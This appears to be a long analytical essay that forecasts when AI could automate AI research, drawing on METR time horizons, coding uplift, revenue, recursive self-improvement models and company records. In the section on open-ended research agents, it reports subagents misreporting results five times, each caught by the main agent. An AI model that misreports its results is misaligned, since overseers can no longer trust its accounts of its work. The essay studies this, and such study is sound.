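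It is also hard to choose which success rate to use. The 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together, so both gave similar growth rates. Then Opus 4.6 scored well above the trend at 50% and roughly on it at 80%. By Todd's figures, its 50% horizon was 14 times its 80% horizon, while the ratio for Mythos Preview was about four. A change that large between two models two months apart is probably mostly noise, and a commenter under *METR Time Horizons* points out that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% scores.

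A forecaster can also pick a date and calculate the horizon expected by then, which avoids choosing a level in advance. If the horizon is 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 7,200 hours, or more than three working years, by the end of 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 580 hours, or 14 working weeks. These are forecasts of a benchmark result, and a forecaster still has to decide whether a system with that result could run a laboratory.

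Naam doubts it, because AI does much worse on real research tasks than on METR's. But he concedes that exponential growth closes large gaps fairly quickly, since a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, closing that gap would take 28 months, which would push most of the dates in the table past the end of 2028. The delay would be longer if AI also improves more slowly on real tasks, as he thinks it does.

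### If the trend bends

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in the time horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which was cheap to increase while it used a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, they can't keep multiplying it without spending far more. If the horizon doubled every 3.5 months until December 2026 and every seven months after that, it would grow from 16 to 2,000 hours by July 2029. Without the slowdown, it would get there in March 2028. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but they don't cover 2027.

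The horizon could also start to grow faster than exponentially. Todd reports that many people expect this at some point, because a system that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on his post has moved away from this view. Junior software developers who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't automatically lead a large project for years, and the commenter sees no reason for AI to be different. People usually learn to lead large projects by doing it, and an AI company can't easily generate thousands of year-long projects for a model to practise on.

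Small changes in the doubling time can move the forecast date a lot. If every doubling takes four months, the seven doublings end in July 2028. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they end in December 2027. If each takes 10% more time, they end in May 2029. With doubling times that keep shrinking by 10%, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so the horizon would pass any length by July 2029. That can't literally happen, but forecasters who agree about everything measured so far can still disagree by years because they assume the doubling time will change at different rates.

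After Mythos Preview, Forecasting AI Futures calculated that if the horizon began to double every month, it would reach about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. The author did not think this likely, and it didn't happen among public models. The horizon would have had to reach nearly 2,800 hours by September, but Astra managed about a week. Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, expected too little progress. By February, when she wrote Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she already thought the software engineering forecasts she had made for 2026 on 14 January were much too conservative.

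### Forecasting from coding speed and revenue

Because the required horizon is so uncertain, the AI Futures Project looked for measures whose required level is easier to guess. Its favourite is coding uplift, the labour uplift of a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the project subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder grows exponentially.

In August Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, which would take about 21 months and put the automated coder in May 2028.

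This method is less sensitive to the required level than the horizon method. The project's full model uses a required uplift of 32 in its median case, and using that number here delays the automated coder only until September 2028. The main uncertainty is instead the present uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR had measured 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, but believed this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and starting from that figure gives a date of spring 2030.

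The growth rate is no easier to measure. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's trend. They argue that the surveys are still usable because a constant exaggeration would not affect the growth rate much. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, thought growth was slower. With 3.5 months, the automated coder would arrive in November 2027, six months earlier than with five. Choosing five months therefore delayed his forecast by about as much as he had brought it forward in April by cutting the required horizon by two thirds.

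The project's other new measure is revenue. A forecaster guesses how much an AI company would earn by the time its AI could replace its engineers, then checks how fast revenue is approaching that amount. Todd likes revenue because it's hard to game, as customers are unlikely to keep paying for AI that doesn't help them. By his count, the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Revenue takes two years to grow tenfold at the 2024 rate and about 13 months at the 2026 rate.

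Some of that acceleration could come from adding together the revenues of companies that grow at different rates. For example, one company might earn $20 billion and triple its revenue every year, while another earns $2 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows by a factor of 3.6 in the first year, 4.8 in the second and 6.7 in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd thinks something like this has happened with OpenAI and Anthropic. Once the faster company earns most of the total, either its growth continues and the industry grows faster than before, or it slows because there are few customers left to take from its rivals.

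The AI Futures Model uses the horizon, uplift or revenue to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and each of its authors weights the three methods differently. It then simulates how quickly a company reaches that amount, allowing for AI's growing help with research. An August update added the time it takes to train a new model before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

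### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues used a new kind of measurement from METR's report on Anthropic to calculate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. They call this five months ahead of *AI 2027* because the scenario doesn't reach that level until about April 2027. The comparison covers only this number, so events could be behind the scenario in other ways.

They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) with several methods.

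| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research that AI handles keeps rising as before | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capability index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
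| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software-only singularity happens | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All these dates fall within the two-year window, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, and two of them depend on its employees' estimates of their own productivity, which may be too high. Davidson's model assumes the singularity that sceptics such as Erdil consider unlikely. However, the first three methods make no allowance for AI further speeding up its own development, so their dates would be too late if it does.

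The filtered model gives the earliest date and deserves the most suspicion. It runs many simulated futures with different assumptions and keeps those in which AI's speed-up matches METR's figure. Under 4% of the futures in Kokotajlo's August version had sped up that much, so the filter keeps a small, unusual group. Their early dates are informative only if the model's explanation for the early speed-up is correct.

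There is some reason to think the median surviving future doesn't match what has happened. In that future, AI's research taste matched a median researcher's by September 2026, but in OpenAI's November survey, its researchers said they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention. Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress 1.2 times in May, makes the forecast later because it rules out many surviving futures that reached 1.7 times by a steeper path.

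The 1.7 figure comes from multiplying a guess by an estimate. With a figure of 1.2, at the low end of METR's range, the August forecasts might have needed little revision. Mowshowitz likewise warns that a slightly different rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out which of their assumptions had failed but could not reach a strong conclusion. They moved their dates by a year or more without knowing what was wrong with the model behind the old ones.

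## Can the gains feed on themselves?

AI that speeds up AI research produces better AI, which can speed up research again. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on whether each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires. In two detailed estimates from September 2026, the loop is too weak to sustain itself. In November, METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, and Ajeya Cotra's naive extrapolation from that finding had superintelligence arriving within a year. Both sides use similar formulas and disagree mainly about the inputs, which nobody has measured well.

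### More labour against harder ideas

Let S stand for algorithmic efficiency. When S doubles, a company needs half as much training compute to get the same result. Economists often model progress of this kind with a formula like

growth rate of S ∝ (L^a × E^(1−a))^k × S^(−b)

where L is research labour, human and AI together, and E is experiment compute. The other three symbols are fixed numbers:

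- *a* lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight of labour. At 0.5, doubling the labour helps as much as doubling the experiment compute.
- *k* gives the effect of more research input of both kinds. At 1, doubling both doubles the growth rate. Below 1 it does less, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- *b* gives the rate at which ideas get harder to find. At 0.7, a laboratory whose labour and chips stay the same makes progress 38% more slowly after S has doubled.

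Now suppose that AI does the research, and that its labour rises in proportion to S because better algorithms let the same chips do more work. If experiment compute stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to S^(ak−b), so it rises over time if ak is greater than b and falls if ak is smaller.

If *a* is 0.5 and *k* is 1, doubling S doubles the AI labour, which raises total research input by 41%. But ideas also get harder to find. If *b* is 0.3, this cuts the progress from each unit of input by 19%, so growth is 15% faster than before the doubling. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. If *b* is 0.7, the cut is 38%, growth is 13% slower, and the next three doublings take 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months.

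Even in the accelerating case, S takes almost three years to grow a thousandfold, compared with about ten years in the slowing case. So a loop barely strong enough to accelerate would not produce an explosion by the end of 2028 unless something else had already made progress very fast.

The history of a technology gives a rough idea of how *k* compares with *b*. If research input and efficiency have both been growing steadily, the extra input must have just offset the growing difficulty, so *k*/*b* equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of the input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have been tripling every year, which makes *k* equal to *b*. In that case, if AI labour rose only in proportion to S, growth could speed up only if *a* exceeded 1, which it can't. For growth to speed up, each gain in efficiency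 would have to increase the useful work of AI researchers by a larger proportion than the gain itself.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra worked backwards from METR's result to what it implied about Anthropic's researchers. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so better algorithms had to account for all of the acceleration in overall progress (growth in effective compute).

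If algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress, doubling total progress through algorithms alone means raising their contribution to five thirds of the old total, so algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast. If they supplied half, it must be three times as fast. Cotra widened this range to two to three times because METR was unsure how large the acceleration was and how much of it came from AI.

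She then assumed that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. With *a* at 0.5 and no extra experiment compute, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra's last step allows for diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, laboratories kept up their pace by hiring people and buying chips at a fairly steady rate. At twice that pace, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, but the human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimated that after several months the necessary uplift would be perhaps tenfold, though she considered substantially more or less plausible.

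The formula shows why this last step is so uncertain. With *k* and *b* both at 1, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast takes about six times the labour at first. That rises to ten times when S is 25% higher than it would have been without AI, and to 25 times when S is double what it would have been.

A tenfold uplift speeds up research much more than a tenfold increase in staff would, because ten people working at once have to divide the work and wait for each other. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

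Ryan Greenblatt did a similar calculation for Redwood Research after Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. He gives labour slightly more weight than compute (0.55 against 0.45) and assumes algorithms account for two thirds of progress. A fourfold uplift would then make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take about a 5.3-fold uplift, leaving aside diminishing returns. He also considers labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and either would change these results a great deal.

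| Source of the estimate | Weight of labour | Labour uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, labour weighted heavily | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Greenblatt, main estimate | 0.55 | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | Not given | About 8 |
| Cotra, before diminishing returns | 0.5 | 4–9 |
| Cotra, after diminishing returns | 0.5 | About 10 |
| Greenblatt, compute weighted heavily | 0.3 | 21 |
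| Anthropic, document on Mythos Preview | Not given | About 40 |

Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's figure. He was probably right, since six months later, when staff reported an uplift of 12, METR found roughly a doubled pace. But he also put the true uplift from Mythos Preview at only about 1.55. He wrote that if he came to believe in a real fourfold uplift, his median for the automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matched humans at AI research from five years away to about 2.5. Cotra infers an uplift more than twice that large.

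### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra extends the same reasoning into the future. As AI improves, it speeds up researchers more, so the next improvement arrives sooner and speeds them up again.

In a very simple model of compounding, this could take only about a year. Suppose the pace of progress doubles each time AI improves by a fixed amount, and the first doubling takes a year. At twice the pace, the same improvement takes six months, then three months, then six weeks, so all the doublings after the first fit into 12 months.

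This arithmetic is extremely sensitive to the initial acceleration. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If the pace rose by a factor of 2.9 in the first year, the series ends after another six months. With a factor of 1.4 it takes another two and a half years, and with 1.1 another ten. Counting only the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, about 1.7 times, it takes another 17 months.

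Cotra's conclusion holds only if the acceleration compounds. She agrees that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR thought other causes played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, so even the first doubling may not have come from AI speeding up its own development.

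A laboratory also has to train each new model before the model can help with research, which limits how quickly it can complete each round of improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, calls the length of a round the generation time. Unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, growth can be faster than exponential but can't head towards infinity at a fixed date.

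Suppose that no doubling of the pace can take less than three months. After the six-month doubling, each later one takes three months, and the pace a year from now is 16 times the old one. That might well be enough for superintelligence, though it is far from infinite.

### Two estimates of a weaker loop

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether the loop can sustain itself, meaning that AI keeps accelerating progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. On their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because they assume *k* and *b* are equal, the loop sustains itself only if those seven points also triple total research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

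Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the effect of each point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and if it brought the fourfold uplift that staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point increased the uplift by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think even this estimate is too high, because staff very likely overestimated the uplift and because labour is only one part of research.

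They also expect the value of a point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. So they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but was getting stronger and might do so in the near future.

Ramez Naam was more sceptical in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion the same month. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He points to OpenAI's records, in which AI completed only 86% of tasks of under 15 minutes without human help. He also cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them autonomously. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he "could well be next".

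Cunningham's calculation would also produce a gap as large as Naam's if it used a different estimate of the uplift. In METR's survey, technical workers reported that the value of their work had risen 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, that is 2–4% a point, which makes the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak. If labour counts for only half of research effort, the loop is 7 to 14 times too weak.

Other defensible numbers lead to the opposite conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an estimate that covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold growth a year. With tenfold growth, *k* is about twice *b*, and the required gain falls from 15% a point to about 7%. Their 9% would then be more than enough, though halving it to allow for the role of compute would again make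 it too low.

The requirement may also need to be higher. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research input has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit has produced less progress than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

These numbers are so uncertain that the same formula can describe a loop that is far too weak or already strong enough. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called their calibration "very loose". They listed several bottlenecks that might make an acceleration fade, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

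### Does METR's result change the inputs?

METR's report came about two months after both estimates, and it raised the most important input. Staff reported an uplift of 12 in October, compared with four in April. But Anthropic's models also improved quickly in those six months, gaining about 14 points on Anthropic's index at the rate METR measured. The threefold rise in reported uplift therefore comes to about 8% per point, slightly less than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for the earlier period.

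A lab can speed up because each point of capability helps more or because it has gained more points. Only the first raises the value that Cunningham and colleagues compare with 15%, so the higher uplift does not by itself show that the loop has become stronger.

The result changes if staff exaggerated much more in April than in October. Going from Greenblatt's 1.55 to Cotra's ten in six months would mean nearly 14% per point, close to the threshold. Halving that to allow for the role of compute gives about 7%, which is too low if algorithmic efficiency triples every year but about right if it grows tenfold a year. These calculations also assume that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch's, which may not be true.

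METR's finding is harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate, since a loop as weak as he estimates should not have contributed much to a doubling. Naam still held his view later in November, but he made little use of Anthropic's data, saying that Anthropic had not published anything as detailed as OpenAI had. If METR is right about how much of the acceleration came from AI, Naam's inputs need revising, at least for Anthropic.

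METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below 50% after allowing for extra experiment compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips, since otherwise many of their ideas would go untested. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is a separate input.

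AI may still have been the underlying cause over the past year, because the extra chips were only worth having once AI had made the researchers faster. But better algorithms don't produce chips, and a laboratory that has moved its spare chips into research can't do so again. If AI's own contribution was a speed-up of less than 1.45 times, the simple compounding above would take more than two years from now.

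A doubling could also be a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on. Suppose half the cost of a training run comes from work that AI can make cheaper and half from work that it can't. Progress would look very fast while AI was reducing the first half, but even if AI cut that half to nothing, the run would still cost half as much as before.

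Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, then has much less to do unless its reach improves. They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but it may have looked while many easy improvements remained.

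### When ideas outnumber chips

The formula becomes less plausible as AI labour grows. If *a* is 0.5 and *k* is 1, a million times as much labour on the same chips would make progress a thousand times as fast, which is hard to believe when each idea needs an experiment. Greenblatt trusts his version only for increases below about thirtyfold.

In a stricter formula, labour and compute each limit how much the other can contribute. One example uses the harmonic mean of the two, which is always less than twice the smaller one. Ten times the labour then makes algorithmic progress only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinite labour would only double its speed. Doubling the speed of overall progress requires algorithms to improve at least 2.5 times as fast, so under this formula no amount of AI labour could achieve that without more compute.

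If METR is right that AI caused most of the doubling, and experiment compute had not been growing unusually fast, a limit that strict can't be correct. But if Anthropic gave its researchers 2.5 times as many chips, as well as AI that made them 2.5 times as fast, either formula would predict the acceleration. Anthropic has not published how much its researchers' compute grew, so we can't tell from the acceleration whether the bottleneck is weak or severe.

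Experiments already use most research compute. In 2024, final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A laboratory can get more from the rest by testing ideas on smaller models or running fewer useless experiments, and better AI would help with both. But tests on small models can mislead. One study found that pretraining algorithms had improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier-scale models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some improvements help only models that take a lot of compute to train.

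Attempts to measure the bottleneck directly have not settled much. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies shifted between researchers and chips as their relative prices changed, with inconclusive results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be a good but expensive experiment. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

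METR found no sign of a serious shortage of compute for experiments at Anthropic, but that is weak evidence about a laboratory with a hundred times as much AI labour. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that nobody knows how research proceeds with far more talent than compute. He thinks progress could fizzle out completely or "go vertical".

Over a longer period, AI might also relieve the shortage. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two larger loops, in which AI also designs better chips and eventually helps produce more of them. Forethought thinks the software loop alone is more likely than not to accelerate after full automation, and the loop that includes chip production is very likely to do so eventually. It expects longer delays once hardware is involved, so the larger loops are less relevant to 2028.

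### Autonomy without an explosion

Fully automating research would not necessarily cause the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good expected, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat automation and self-sustaining acceleration as separate events. Naam does too. He expects AI to eventually improve itself autonomously, but doubts this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

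Acceleration could also come before autonomy. If people still did a tenth of the research but each new model sped up the rest enough, progress could keep accelerating while the laboratory still needed its senior scientists. The feedback would then raise the probability of autonomy by the end of 2028 by bringing it closer. Some of the November methods put the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or 2028 without any further acceleration from feedback, so an early date does not require a self-sustaining loop.

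A loop that fails the test could still produce large gains. Suppose that in the slowing case from earlier, where *b* is 0.7, efficiency has been tripling every year. The laboratory then automates its research and can run enough AI researchers to multiply its labour by 25 at once. Growth immediately becomes five times as fast. Efficiency rises about fortyfold in the first year, eightfold in the second and fourfold in the third, and by the fourth it is back to roughly tripling. Growth slows throughout, but after two years efficiency is more than 300 times what it was, compared with nine times without automation.

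## What can AI researchers still not do?

The feedback formulas assume AI labour can replace any part of a researcher's work. In 2026 that was close to true for much of the engineering, but AI systems were far worse at deciding what to investigate, noticing that an approach had failed, and finishing a long project without correction. The best evidence for this comes from one small experiment and from OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI.

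### Two unpublished questions

Tests of AI research usually give the system a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to do without one. They found two research groups with papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent the central question of each paper, and one of the paper's authors graded the agent's work like a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the grader has spent months on the same question.

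One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a prediction model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional GPU credit and full web access. It could delegate work to subagents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

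The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, got crashing machines working again and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the data paper got a 1. Both graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and they found a few minor results interesting. But they said the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

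### How the agents went wrong

The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It tried one, saw some positive results and settled on it after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline but didn't look for another approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

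Criticism didn't lead either agent to start again, although both finished with more than half their model credit unspent. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

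Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make a better paper. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The personas agent even ran a test that overturned its own main claim. It was careful about accuracy but much worse at judging whether its claims were worth making.

Two rejections are weak evidence on their own. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that was right, and the two outcomes were independent, both papers would fail about half the time. The agents' logs are more informative, since the same mistakes appeared in both runs and in two earlier trial runs. The team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. But interpreting logs takes judgement,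 and some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was imminent. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach.

Poor scaffolding might also explain the failures. Scaffolding is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, instructions and a way to keep notes. The bug forced the session to restart 14 times in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the data question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex software. Whenever the agent stopped early, the software restarted it with a new review of its draft.

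This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so it had little left to test the one it chose. It used a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But it also ended with a negative finding and no new contribution. The scaffolding bug therefore probably wasn't the main cause, although a much better scaffold might still help.

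The models the study tested are a bigger limitation. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic had restricted its Fable 5 model's ability to do frontier AI research, so the study couldn't test the company's strongest system. In the trial runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, and it wrote worse and read less of the literature than it did with reasoning turned on. The main failures remained even with reasoning on, which suggests that judgement may improve more slowly than other abilities.

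Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. The company Sakana submitted three to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company, Intology, reported an acceptance at a main conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such acceptances, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a rerun would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

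### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Company records cover far more work than two papers do, and they cover more recent models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long tasks that researchers had given to coding agents would have taken a person, and whether the agents had succeeded. The analysis included only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, so it probably left out much of the open-ended work.

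According to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. They did well at answering technical questions (72%) and badly at building environments for training and testing models (29%), according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The lowest of these rates, 25%, was for writing the code that runs finished models. Some of the remaining difficulty is therefore in engineering, at least in a large company's own complicated software.

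In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used such records to estimate the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. His estimates were nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied lengths more than 100 times greater. Google published data for only one period, so its data can't show a trend. At OpenAI, the 80% length grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend, which would have roughly doubled it.

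This length barely grew even though success on long tasks more than doubled. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates shows how both can be true. The assumptions are that success falls with task length along the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses, and that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
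| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Length at 50% success (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Length at 80% success (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

On these figures, the length of task that AI completes 50% of the time doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% length hardly changed because AI still failed too many of the short tasks, even though it completed many more of the long ones.

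The 80% row is fragile because it lies far outside the range of the two task groups. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the last figure would be 24 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he had adjusted his figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Such flaws matter a lot at an 80% success rate. If they make one task in ten impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and even a large improvement in the model may barely show in the results.

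Researchers also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, including harder tasks of the same length, so a steady success rate can hide real progress. The success rate can also overstate progress if researchers learn which tasks to avoid delegating. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warned that such changes might explain part of the improvement it reported. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same. Naam's data are therefore better than a benchmark for judging how reliable AI is at real research now, but worse for judging how fast it is improving.

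The 80% length at the end of the two-year window depends heavily on how fast it grows. If it doubled every 3.6 months from its October 2026 level of 16 minutes, the pace METR reported in November, it would reach about 40 hours by the end of 2028. That is a working week, which is still short for a research project. If it doubled once a year, it would reach only about 72 minutes. Naam expects slow progress and had already calculated, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself.

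### How often people have to help

More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI counted as successes in September involved human help, and many of them might have failed without it. OpenAI's report doesn't show whether the person helping answered a question that any new colleague would ask or noticed that the whole approach was wrong. A laboratory could easily reduce the need for the first kind of help by training staff to give clearer instructions, but it would find it much harder to do without people who notice wrong approaches.

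The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with AI still needing frequent human help. If a six-hour task needs two ten-minute corrections from a researcher, automating those corrections would save little time, but a laboratory without human researchers would need another way to make them.

The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, Infobae reports. These choices were hypothetical, but researchers who thought AI could run their projects alone would presumably have been willing to give up more than 40% of their team's staff.

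### Why choosing may matter more than coding

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that over a weekend AI could complete experiments that used to take him a week to code. He still wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

When chips are scarce, research taste can save a lot of them. Suppose a laboratory has 200 proposed experiments, of which ten would lead to a better model, and enough chips to run 20 of them. Someone who chooses at random will find one of the ten on average. Someone four times as good at choosing will find four. The laboratory would need enough chips for 80 experiments to do as well by choosing at random. Writing the code faster wouldn't help, because the chips are already in use.

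OpenAI's staff think people still have better research taste than AI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement and experiment planning among the weaknesses they reported. In the September data, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This may be partly because people who enjoy choosing research directions don't ask an AI to do it.

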